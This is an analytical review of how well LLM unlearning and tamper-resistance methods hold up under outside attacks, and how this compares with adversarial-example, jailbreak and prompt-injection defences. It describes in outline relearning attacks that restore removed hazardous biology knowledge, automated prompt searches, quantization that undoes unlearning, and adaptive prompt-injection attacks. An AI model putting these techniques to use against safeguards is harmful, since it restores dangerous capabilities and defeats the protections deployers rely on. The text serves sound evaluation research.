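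For a filtered model, the claim that relearning takes as much training as learning from scratch is true almost by definition, but it doesn't establish how much training that is. The main attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much, and suggest that good training data may be harder to obtain. They report the attack at only one learning rate, although TAR's apparent resistance depended heavily on the learning rate used.

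### Outside tests of filtering

O'Brien and colleagues released their models, which let other researchers attack them. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rescaled some of the weights without changing any answers. The filtered model relearned more slowly than the unfiltered one before rescaling, but afterward the gap could shrink or even reverse. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance of its own.

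That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Each run lasted only 293 steps, with three runs per condition, one learning rate and 100 held-out questions. Rosati and colleagues also trained and tested on the full WMDP biology set, including the questions that models can guess from the options. Without rescaling, the filtered model finished at 45 per cent on the held-out questions, about what always choosing the longest option would give. The models may therefore have learned, in part, to guess answers from the options.

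Their theoretical argument is stronger. Suppose that an input $x$ is either 1 or −1, the right output is $x$, and the model computes $ax$ with $a = 0$. It outputs 0 every time, so its output contains no information about the right answer. But its loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(ax-x)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2,$$

and one training step of size 1 moves $a$ from 0 to 1, after which every answer is right. A model can thus lack a piece of knowledge completely and still learn it at once. Slow relearning, in turn, may only reflect how somebody happened to scale the weights.

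Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested filtering on different models and a different subject. They removed medical text from the training data of models with up to a billion weights, then counted how much of it each model had to train on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, 100,000 tokens were enough. The *Deep Ignorance* attack used 305 million, but the two figures measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style, without being able to answer questions about them.

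Still, Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate and schedule that worked best against each model, and their result is a good reason not to treat 305 million tokens as a general figure for filtering. Their own method adds a step of gradient ascent on medical text at regular intervals throughout the original training. This raised the number of tokens required to 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Applying RMU to the filtered model after training raised it only to 150,000.

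### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

Filtering requires a developer to sort the whole training set before training begins. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to get similar resistance after training. In distillation, a student model is trained to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities. A student that starts from random weights can learn only from those outputs, so knowledge that the teacher retains but no longer shows in its outputs should not transfer to the student.

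Their first experiment isolates the effect of the starting weights. They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model and a model with random weights to imitate the reference. Both matched its outputs almost perfectly. But when they were trained on Korean, the bilingual model learned it far faster, while the other model learned at about the same speed as the reference. The researchers found the same pattern with a larger model that was supposed to forget multiplication and division. A model can therefore behave just like a retrained one and still retain knowledge it was supposed to lose, which is a problem for any score that compares only outputs, including TOFU's forget quality.

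Lee and colleagues then trained student models to imitate teachers that had been unlearned with three standard methods. They attacked the students for 500 steps at ten learning rates and reported the attacker's best result at each point. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, some almost as slowly as the retrained model. RMU worked less well in arithmetic, where the teacher had already lost much of its ability to add and subtract.

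A fresh student needs about as many training steps as the original model did. A cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the unlearned model only partly and repairs it by distillation. The student starts from

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ is the share of the old weights to discard. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as the retrained model for 60 to 80 per cent of the computing cost, and it needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

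The results on weapons knowledge are weaker. With $\alpha$ set to 0.25 on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, UNDO slowed relearning on WMDP, but MMLU fell from 55 to 49 per cent, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. At 0.6, the value in the main small-scale comparison, MMLU dropped to 25 per cent, the score expected from random guessing. Lee and colleagues attribute the weak results to too little training, since they had the compute to repair the model on only 300 million tokens. This is plausible, because repair at 0.6 in the language experiment took about 35 per cent of the original training data, which for Gemma would be some 700 billion tokens. Until someone tests a repair of that length, the evidence that UNDO can match a retrained model is limited to Korean and arithmetic.

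For those small models, this is direct evidence for the hardest claim, that relearning takes as much training as learning from scratch, because the retrained model went through the same attack. The WMDP experiment had no retrained model for comparison, so it supports only a lower score on ordinary questions and slower relearning. Lee and colleagues did not test adversarial prompts or attacks longer than 500 steps. O'Brien and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues' work as consistent with the findings of *Deep Ignorance*, but did not rerun the method.

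### An attack designed against one's own method

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, argue that changing an existing model's weights can still work if the change is made in the right place. On Llama 3.1, they found that relearning attacks and older unlearning methods concentrate their changes in the same few directions, which harmless text also uses. RepSelect weakens the 512 most prominent directions in each update before applying it, an approach similar to CIR and MCU.

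Their tests avoid several common faults. The researchers gave every method 30 tuning trials on each of 15 combinations of model and dataset, and judged each trial by the model's score after relearning. All methods had to stay within the same limit on damage, measured by how much the model's predictions on Wikipedia text changed. For WMDP, the attacker trained the model on half of the facts and the researchers tested it on the other half, as Deeb and Roger had done. The main results average each method's ten best trials, which makes every method look better than it typically is, but the researchers reached the same conclusion when they compared median trials.

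The table gives the average probability per token of the correct answer on WMDP biology, for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights.

| Model | Before the attack | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.0% | 16.8% |
| NPO | 13.7% | 14.8% |
| RepSelect | 2.0% | 3.8% |

After relearning, RepSelect is 13 points below the original and NPO only 2. Across all 15 combinations, RepSelect's reduction was 4 to 40 times as large as the best rival's. But on this dataset most of the gap existed before the attack, because NPO could hardly unlearn anything within such a tight limit on damage. The recovery fraction calculated from these probabilities is 13 per cent for RepSelect and 48 per cent for NPO, which is a smaller but still real difference. When Sondej and colleagues loosened the limit up to 30-fold, every rival stayed above 11 per cent, but they did not retune the methods for each new limit.

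They also designed two attacks with RepSelect in mind. In one, the attacker weakens the prominent directions as RepSelect does, to concentrate on those it changed. In the other, the attacker removes the prominent directions altogether. Both recovered less than ordinary relearning, and the researchers conclude that knowing the method gives an attacker no advantage. The result shows only that these two attacks don't help. An informed attacker can always use ordinary relearning, so we learn little about the strongest adaptive attack from one that recovers less. Sondej and colleagues now recommend a slightly different version of RepSelect, which they tested against ordinary relearning but not against either adaptive attack.

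The ordinary attack also used only ten passes through 282 sentences. The researchers tuned its learning rate so that the gains levelled off within those ten passes. This makes the test more convincing, but BECON's success against attacks of that length did not last.

RepSelect did much worse on behaviour. On answers that encourage cruelty to animals, relearning raised the Llama model's probability per token from 12.8 to 17.8 per cent, above the original model's 15.6 per cent before any relearning. Sondej and colleagues report that this is still 13 per cent lower than the original model's probability after the same training. They point out that over a 50-token answer the difference compounds to $0.87^{50}$, or about a thousandth of the original model's probability. But that figure applies to one exact wording, and a model can give the same advice in many others.

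There is good evidence that the model fails ordinary questions about hazardous facts, including on a test with free-text answers. The evidence on adversarial prompts is thin, since the researchers tried only prompts with five or ten sample questions. They left out jailbreaks because those target refusals, although jailbreaks had worked on an RMU model. The model recovered little on held-out facts and almost nothing after training on unrelated text, which suggests that much of the knowledge is gone from the weights. But no model without the knowledge took the same tests, so nobody can tell whether such a model would also get 3.8 per cent, and the claim about the difficulty of relearning remains untested. These figures all come from the method's developers, who have published their code and the logs of their main experiments, so others can try stronger attacks.

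## How often published methods fail when others test them

RMU, TAR and RepNoise all looked weaker in other researchers' tests than in their developers' papers. Several groups have now tested many methods at once, which helps show how common this is. Their attacks range from rewording a question to retraining the model.

Two groups gave the attacker access to the model itself. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained unlearned models further on harmless public text. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked weights and activations and released 64 models for others to study. Casper's 2025 talk was based on this second paper.

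Three groups tested unlearned models using only prompts: Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*; Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) in *REBEL*; and Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, ran unlearned models as agents, which reason in steps and call tools, and searched everything the agents wrote for the forgotten facts. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) and *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested whether rounding a model's weights restores forgotten knowledge.

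| Study | Methods and how they were chosen | Access and budget | What counted as failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | 2: RMU's released model, and NPO | Weights and activations; 5 to 1,000 training examples, or a prompt prefix | Much of the lost accuracy returns | Both failed, NPO less easily |
| Deeb and Roger | 3, including RMU | Weights; training on 628 facts | Other facts return | All failed on knowledge from ordinary training; 2 mostly held on invented birthdays |
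| Hu and colleagues | 6: five popular methods, and RMU | Further training on a little related text | Forgotten answers return | 5 failed, RMU partly |
| Che and colleagues | 8 defences | 11 attacks, including changes to weights and activations | Any attack succeeds | None withstood all 11 |
| Qi and colleagues | 2 tamper-resistant methods | Weights; up to 1,000 steps | Protection largely disappears | Both failed |
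| Jang and colleagues | 8, chosen for variety | Prompts; sample questions and eight kinds of rewording | Accuracy on WMDP biology rises sharply | 1 failed, 3 held, 4 held with reduced general ability |
| Rybak and colleagues | 8: seven on TOFU, six on WMDP biology | Prompts; up to 4,220 per question | Any prompt draws out the answer | 8–60% of TOFU questions, 31–93% of WMDP questions |
| Gupta and colleagues | 4: the stronger methods out of six | Prompts; eight styles, rewritten after a failure | Leak score above 0.2 | 73–84% of responses; 87.5% without unlearning |
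| *K-Bench* | 20 that ran from start to finish on its task | 200 fixed questions to an agent | Facts leak, other knowledge suffers or the agent breaks | No verified removal; agent broke in 32 of 60 runs |
| *Catastrophic Failure* | Methods that also try to preserve usefulness | Rounding weights to 4 bits | Forgotten knowledge returns | Average share retained rose from 21% to 83% |
| Khan and Sohel | 7 rivals to their own method | Rounding a small add-on to 4 bits | Forget accuracy above 5% | 4 failed; 3 had never forgotten |

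### Prompts, further training and what "held" means

The results of Jang and colleagues are better for unlearning than their title suggests. Of the eight methods, only ELM, which trains a small add-on to erase a concept, clearly failed. The ELM model scored about 30 per cent on WMDP biology, but 57.3 per cent when the researchers put Hindi filler text before each question. The original model scored 66.5 per cent. RMU, circuit breaking and PB&J withstood the testing, and their models kept their general ability.

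The other four, including TAR and RepNoise, also resisted, but they scored lower on a short version of MMLU, so part of their resistance may come from damage to the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* found the same problem in relearning tests on 11 unlearned models. RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy and Adaptive RMU 30, while models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little.

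Jang and colleagues describe RMU and TAR as robust at removing knowledge, but a test with prompts can't establish that. Their result supports only the narrower claim that a fixed set of rewordings doesn't bring the answers out. Both methods failed when other researchers trained the models further, and RMU has also failed against prompt-based jailbreaks spread over several turns.

Hu and colleagues gave their attacker neither the original model nor the full forget set. For WMDP, they picked 15 questions, found public articles on the same subjects and had GPT write paragraphs of general knowledge that contained no direct answers. They then trained five unlearned versions of Zephyr on these paragraphs. To measure the effect, they had the models answer 70 questions in their own words and had another model grade the answers from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr model averaged 5.92. The unlearned versions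 averaged between 1.06 and 2.19 before the extra training and between 4.97 and 6.20 after it.

Three of the five retrained versions scored higher than the original model, so the grades must reflect more than recovered knowledge. The unlearned models had been writing in fragments, which any training on ordinary prose might fix. The original model also partly refused some requests, which would have lowered its grade.

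Their TOFU experiment is harder to explain away. They chose one book by each forgotten author, trained the unlearned model only on text that never mentioned that book, and checked whether the model could supply the title. After light unlearning, it did so more than 70 per cent of the time, and a model would not guess a title like *Le Petit Sultan*. Recovery became harder with more unlearning, so the same method can fail or partly work depending on how long it is run.

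### Two prompt searches with different answers

Rybak and colleagues automated the search for prompts. One model rewrites a question in many ways, the unlearned model answers each version, and a judge model scores from 0 to 1 how much of the forgotten answer appears. The first model then rewrites the highest-scoring prompts, for up to five rounds. Gupta and colleagues used this design to attack four of the same methods, also on TOFU. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

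| Method | Rybak and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 16.5 | 84.3 |
| AltPO | 30.0 | 75.3 |
| NPO | 36.3 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 60.0 | 74.7 |

RMU is the strongest of the four methods in one column and the weakest in the other. Both columns' results depend on the test as well as the method. The two studies used models and forget sets of different sizes, but their thresholds for counting an answer as leaked differed even more. The judge used by Rybak and colleagues classed answers scoring around 0.8 as not leaked, while Gupta and colleagues counted anything above 0.2 as leaked. One study also checked whether any prompt worked for a question, while the other averaged over eight styles of attack.

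Another weakness of the search by Rybak and colleagues is that the model writing the prompts has access to the correct answer. On WMDP it also has access to the probability of each option, and can keep rewriting the prompt until the right letter is the most probable. A model that picked one of four options at random would have a $1-0.75^{10}$, or 94 per cent, chance of giving the right letter at least once in ten independent tries. Rewordings don't produce independent guesses (gradient ascent with a retain term reached only 31 per cent), but the effect of repeated tries means that the top score of 93 per cent is not good evidence of recovered biology knowledge. The main experiments did not include a model retrained without the data to be forgotten, which would have shown what the search scores when there is no knowledge to recover.

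### What a retrained model would have scored

Gupta and colleagues conclude that methods with excellent forget scores leak nearly as much under attack as a model that was never unlearned. The attack figures are as reported, but only SimNPO had a nearly perfect forget quality score, 0.999. NPO and AltPO scored 0.919, and RMU scored 0.765. All four scores come from TOFU's smallest task, where even 0.999 is weak evidence of forgetting.

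Even barely adversarial prompts worked. One style mostly told the model to answer from its training data and give the full facts, and it succeeded between 77.5 and 82.5 per cent of the time. For three of the four methods, that was better than the average over all eight styles. If such plain questions recover about four-fifths of the answers, it's odd that the forget scores looked so good. A lenient judge would explain at least some of the discrepancy.

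The automatic judge seems to have been lenient. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand and disagreed with its verdict on three. In one, the model said that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. The judge still scored the answer 0.739 and counted it as a leak. Another invented answer scored 0.213 and also counted as a leak, while a third scored 0.189 and was not counted. A retrained model would also invent answers like these.

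A model without this knowledge would also get some answers right by guessing. The paper's main example is a model unlearned with SimNPO that correctly answered that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could infer from the name. Other responses are much better evidence, because models reproduced whole sentences about an author's prose style and parents almost word for word, which no model would do by luck.

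Gupta and colleagues give no attack score for a retrained model, and the result depends heavily on it. Let $A_U$, $A_O$ and $A_R$ be the attack success rates for the unlearned, original and retrained models. The share of the original model's advantage that survives unlearning is

$$\frac{A_U-A_R}{A_O-A_R}.$$

For NPO, $A_U$ is 72.8 per cent and $A_O$ is 87.5 per cent. If a retrained model scored 20 per cent, 78 per cent of the advantage would have remained, and NPO would have failed badly. If it scored 70 per cent, only 16 per cent would have remained. The examples suggest that the true figure is well above zero, but ten responses are too few to estimate it.

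*K-Bench* does include retrained models, and they change how its results look. The researchers taught three models the birth dates, addresses, occupations and employers of 5,000 invented people, then applied 20 published methods to make them forget 1,000 of these people. Each result gets the score

$$K = (1-\text{leakage})(1-\text{change on retain set})(1-\text{added agent failures}).$$

The best method was different on each model. FLAT, which trains refusals, led on Llama (0.763, against 0.669 for the retrained reference model), RMU on Mistral (0.726 against 0.871) and LoKU on Qwen (0.743 against 0.927). FLAT beat the reference on Llama and leaked nothing there, even when questions were reworded, but it broke the agent completely on Mistral.

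A run counts as a collapse if the agent fails to finish properly on at least half of the questions. On Llama, the retrained model failed on 63 per cent of the forget questions, so even perfect unlearning would have counted as a collapse, and the 16 collapses there are weak evidence of damage. On Mistral, neither the original nor the retrained model had this problem, so the 11 collapses there are real damage. The damage may come from training on plain questions and answers, which can make a model lose the ability to act as an agent.

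A smaller experiment in the same paper gives clearer evidence about whether models keep the knowledge they were meant to forget. The researchers put multiple-choice questions about the forgotten people to Llama models treated with five methods. The retrained model answered 11 per cent correctly, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The NPO model scored 95 per cent. The gradient ascent model scored 59 per cent, even though the method had made it useless for nearly everything. Both methods therefore failed when compared with a proper reference, and ordinary questions were enough to show it. The result held only partly on Mistral, where the NPO model scored 40 per cent.

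### Recovery through compression

People who run models on ordinary hardware often round the weights to four bits, with no intention of attacking anything. Rounding can undo unlearning because unlearning tends to move each weight only slightly. In one common scheme, a weight $w$ becomes

$$\hat{w} = s\cdot\mathrm{round}(w/s), \qquad s = \frac{\max|w|}{7},$$

where the maximum is over one row of weights. If the largest weight in a row is 0.7, the steps are 0.1 apart. A weight that unlearning moved from 0.230 to 0.235 rounds to 0.2 either way. A shift of 0.005 crosses a rounding boundary for only about one weight in 20, so the compressed unlearned model can end up very close to the compressed original.

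In *Catastrophic Failure*, models treated with unlearning methods that try to preserve usefulness still had 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after their weights were rounded to four bits. Rounding involves no training, so the models can't have relearned that knowledge. Plain gradient ascent appeared immune to rounding only because it had destroyed the model.

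The results of Khan and Sohel are less persuasive. They trained a small add-on to do the unlearning and rounded only that. Rounding raised forget accuracy from 2.8 to 26.2 per cent for gradient ascent, and from 0.8 to 15.1 per cent for gradient ascent with a retain term. SalUn missed the 5 per cent limit by a tenth of a point. NPO, RMU and AlphaEdit had failed to remove the data at the shared settings, since their forget accuracy was 57 per cent or more before rounding. The effect also disappeared when the researchers merged the add-on into the main weights before compressing.

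Their own method passed, with forget accuracy of 4.4 per cent after rounding, but its retain accuracy was only 4.5 per cent, compared with more than 50 per cent for the rival methods. They also conclude that 8-bit rounding is harmless, because every method had zero forget accuracy after it. But NPO's forget accuracy was 63.6 per cent before rounding and 61.3 per cent after 4-bit rounding. Since 8-bit rounding is finer, it should not have removed knowledge that 4-bit rounding left in place, so the 8-bit test probably broke the models.

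### What failure rate can anyone state?

Suppose that somebody drew 12 methods at random from everything published, tested them properly, and all 12 failed. Some other methods could still hold. If a share $h$ of all methods would hold, the chance of drawing 12 failures is $(1-h)^{12}$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$h = 1-0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.22.$$

Even if every tested method failed, up to about 22 per cent of all methods could still pass, at 95 per cent confidence. Getting that limit below 5 per cent would require testing 59 randomly chosen methods and finding that all of them fail.

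None of the samples in the table is random. Researchers test methods that have public code or weights, or that their readers already know. Their choices can favour fragile targets, since a team that wants to demonstrate an attack may start with a model it expects to break. They can also favour stronger methods, as when Gupta and colleagues dropped two prompt-based methods that had already done badly on ordinary scores and attacked the other four.

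The studies also test many of the same methods. The method counts of eight studies (all except *K-Bench*, Che and colleagues and *Catastrophic Failure*) add up to 40, but include only 20 different methods. Seven of the eight tested RMU, and many of the other methods are closely related, such as NPO, SimNPO and AltPO. If 12 methods belonged to four families, and the methods in each family always failed or succeeded together, 12 failures would count as only four, and the 22 per cent limit would rise to 53 per cent.

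Attacks that fail may never reach print. Nobody knows how many there are, but it's easy to work out how much they could matter. Let a failed method be $k$ times as likely to appear in a published test as one that held. The share of methods that hold among the published tests is then

$$h_{\text{pub}} = \frac{h}{h+k(1-h)}.$$

With $k=2$, the upper limit on the share of all methods that hold, after 12 failures, rises from 22 to 36 per cent. With $k=5$ it reaches 59 per cent, so most methods could still hold even if all 12 published tests found failures.

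Later papers often generalize from these small samples. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites Łucki and colleagues for the conclusion that existing unlearning methods are not meaningfully more robust than safety training, but Łucki and colleagues tested only two methods. Xiao and colleagues write that state-of-the-art methods show recovery rates above 88 per cent, but that figure comes from Deeb and Roger's tests of three methods and excludes their results for the invented birthdays.

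It is also unclear what counts as a failure of the method. RMU's developers did not claim that it would survive further training, so relearning refutes a stronger claim than theirs. *K-Bench* gave most methods the same training settings, and ten of its versions differ from the released code. *K-Bench* states that its test "neither reproduces nor refutes" a method's results on its home benchmark. It would be unfair to count its runs as 20 failures to meet published claims, but developers who want to use one of these methods in an agent should still take the results seriously.

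Failures can be counted only for one claim at a time. Outside tests that used further training to check whether knowledge was gone from the weights cover nine named methods: RMU, NPO, gradient ascent with and without a retain term, training on wrong answers, SCRUB, a method based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, TAR and RepNoise. All nine failed at least one of these tests. However, Hu and colleagues had no retrained model as a control on WMDP, and RepNoise was protecting refusals. If the nine were a random sample, up to 28 per cent of all methods could still withstand such tests. For resistance to simple rewording, the best available count is one failure in eight.

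## The same problems in other safety subfields

All nine unlearning methods that outsiders tested with further training failed at least once. Judging how poor this record is requires a comparison with other subfields. Defences against adversarial examples and jailbreaks have had similar re-tests, some of them better designed. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, has had a different problem. Its methods often looked good because nobody had compared them with something simpler.

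### Defences against adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, changed so slightly that people barely notice, but enough to make a classifier get it wrong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested the defences against such inputs in papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference. They included every defence claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, except two with mathematical proofs. Of the nine defences they tested, six failed completely and one failed partly.

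Athalye and colleagues tested every eligible paper, so seven in nine is the actual failure rate for that conference, not an estimate from a sample. No re-test of unlearning has had this kind of full coverage. They also kept to the limits that each paper had set for attackers, such as changing each pixel by at most 3 per cent of its range. Each failure therefore contradicted a claim the developers had made, whereas relearning attacks on RMU contradict a stronger claim than its developers made.

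The seven weak defences all made the gradient useless to attackers. Attacks on classifiers usually follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the error. But an attacker who searched another way could still fool these classifiers easily. Athalye and colleagues listed symptoms of this problem. For example, an attacker who may change the image without limit should always succeed, so if the attack fails, the attack itself is faulty. TAR's very large early gradients seem to have protected it in a similar way.

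The other two defences used adversarial training, which creates adversarial examples and trains the classifier to label them correctly. One kept 47 per cent accuracy under attack on a standard set of small photographs, and the other kept 15 per cent under a tighter limit on the attacker. An ordinary classifier gets about 95 per cent of the same photographs right when not under attack, so even the better defence was far from solving the problem. But its developers had tested it properly, and the new attacks did not contradict their claims.

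Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences whose developers had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still bypassed all 13 of the recent defences they chose from three leading conferences.

They chose the 13 by judgement, not at random, so the result can't be used to estimate the field's failure rate. But they took only one defence for each basic idea and reported on every defence they initially selected. The counts for unlearning are weaker in both respects.

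Most of the 13 papers had therefore used the right kind of test and still reached the wrong answer. Developers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Better attacks needed no new techniques, and Tramèr and colleagues call the problem "methodological rather than technical". All but one of the teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. Some papers also lacked a proper baseline. They claimed that adding their defence to adversarial training made a classifier stronger, but many of these combinations were weaker than adversarial training alone.

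### Standard attacks and a public leaderboard

In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose. They ran it on more than 50 models from published papers. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported, often by more than 10 points.

AutoAttack counts an image as safe only if all four attacks fail on it. With $A$ for the set of attacks and $n$ for the number of images, the score is

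$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a\in A}\mathbf{1}\{\text{the classifier is right about image } i \text{ after attack } a\}.$$

If two attacks each fool the classifier on a different half of the images, its average accuracy is 50 per cent. Its AutoAttack score is zero, because AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if the classifier withstands every attack on it. An average such as TAR's headline result hides this kind of failure. The AutoAttack score is still only an upper limit on the classifier's true robustness.

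Croce and others also launched RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on every entry and lowers an entry's score if somebody finds a stronger attack. This made it much harder to get credit for a defence by testing it weakly, and most of the top entries use adversarial training. But the leaderboard only accepts classifiers that AutoAttack can test fairly, which excludes defences that behave randomly or lack a usable gradient. Those kinds of defence misled people in 2018, and each one still needs an attack designed for it. Tramèr and colleagues insisted that nobody can automate this step.

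Practice outside the leaderboard seems to have improved less. *Auto-ART* (2026) still describes a recurring pattern of optimistic claims that fail under stronger attacks. The paper reviews only nine sources and introduces the researchers' own testing software, so it is weak evidence about the whole field. Someone would have to test every eligible paper at a recent conference, as Athalye and colleagues did, to find out whether the failure rate has fallen.

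### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that most researchers who moved from image classifiers to language models did not take these lessons with them. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker tries to make a model working for someone else follow instructions hidden in something it reads, such as an email.

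The 12 defences included special prompts, extra training, filters and secret checks. Most of their developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against four of the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Weaker test | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
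| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a model from a secret task | Near 0% | Succeeded in every case |

Six of the other eight defences also let through more than 90 per cent of attacks, or all of them. MELON, which runs the model twice and compares its actions, let through 76 per cent when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 95 per cent when they did. PIGuard, a filter, did best, letting through 71 per cent.

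One search program attacked each target in 32 sessions of five attempts each, and its best attempt counted. With that many attempts, an attacker may succeed by fooling the automatic judge, which also happened with some prompt attacks on unlearned models. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the subset of tasks used to compare the two, the search program succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on every task.

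The results show that these defences do not stop a determined attacker, but not how much harder each defence makes an attack, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not measure that. A defence that made attacks take ten times as much effort would look the same in their results as one that did nothing. The researchers also followed each defence's own benchmark where they could, and warn that the rates are not comparable between defences.

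Nasr and colleagues also claim that the adaptive testing of language model defences is "strictly worse" than the testing of image defences was a decade earlier. They give good reasons. Many developers reuse fixed lists of old attack prompts, and those who do run an automated search often use a general-purpose one, such as GCG, without modifying it. But Nasr and colleagues don't count how many papers do this. By Tramèr and colleagues' estimate, almost no image defences faced adaptive attacks in 2017, so the testing could hardly have got worse. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that the field started again with testing as poor as it was then.

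Other counts are similar. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhan and others in which each of the eight prompt-injection defences failed against more than half of the attacks. But the re-tests are less independent than their number suggests, because some share authors. Nicholas Carlini is an author of the 2018, 2020 and 2025 studies discussed earlier, and Florian Tramèr is an author of the last two and of the paper by Łucki and colleagues that attacked RMU.

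One of the 12 defences, circuit breaking, also appears in unlearning research, where it withstood simple rewordings of WMDP questions. Nasr and colleagues broke its protection against jailbreaks every time. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites a separate attack by Schwinn and Geisler that also reached a 100 per cent success rate, after three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. Nasr and colleagues' result is better evidence because they used ordinary prompts, while Schwinn and Geisler used soft tokens.

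### What changed in 2026

Some researchers now treat adaptive attacks as a basic requirement. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), every reported number comes from an attacker who knows the defence, and the researchers name the one defence for which they lacked the resources to run such an attack. They present their results as the outcome of a harder test, not as a correction of the original papers, and this distinction is useful for unlearning too. But fixed tests are still in use. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested defences with the same 74 prompts for each model.

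Adaptive tests can have flaws of their own. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign looked strong against fixed attacks but let through up to 50 per cent of adaptive ones. The fixed attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks covered only 40, which the researchers had selected as vulnerable. Part of the gap may therefore come from the choice of cases. All three defences had done even worse in tests by Nasr and colleagues, which used other models and a different attack.

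Some defences have held up. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine defences meant to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. Ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This check resembles the name filter that solved TOFU and probably has the same limit. It can search for a secret the developer has given it, but dangerous advice has no fixed wording to search for.

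Other developers put controls outside the model, such as limits on which actions an agent can take. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that people were more confident in these controls than the evidence justified, because nobody yet knew whether they would withstand a strong attack designed to defeat them. The paper describes how to run such a test and what either result would mean.

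The field still lacks a counterpart to AutoAttack. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) is a step towards one. It turns papers about attacks into working programs and runs them under the same conditions, but it doesn't yet do this for defences. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that its attack succeeded six times on 80 tasks and an existing attack succeeded twice, with 25 queries per task. Comparing it with earlier attacks was hard because few had code that others could run. In contrast, the code for all 13 image defences in the 2020 study was available, at least on request.

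Designing an attack for a specific defence may also become easier. In the workshop paper *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, researchers gave three defences to AI coding assistants, which read the code, worked out its hidden assumptions and wrote attacks. The attacks' success rates rose by up to 50 to 60 per cent. In 2020, this work needed an expert. If assistants can do much of it, developers will have less excuse for skipping it.

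### Interpretability and the missing baseline

Interpretability methods seldom face an attacker, so their usual fault is a missing comparison. The best-documented case is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that tries to break a model's activations into meaningful parts. It represents an activation $x$ as a sum of directions from a large dictionary,

$$x \approx \sum_{j} z_j\, d_j,$$

where each $d_j$ is a direction, called a feature, and nearly all the $z_j$ are zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features. The hope is that each feature will match a concept that people understand, such as baseball, so that researchers can detect the concept or turn it up.

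*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with simpler methods, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Google models. One of these methods, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it. Detection scores give the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Steering scores run from 0 to 2 and combine fluency, relevance and use of the concept.

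| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

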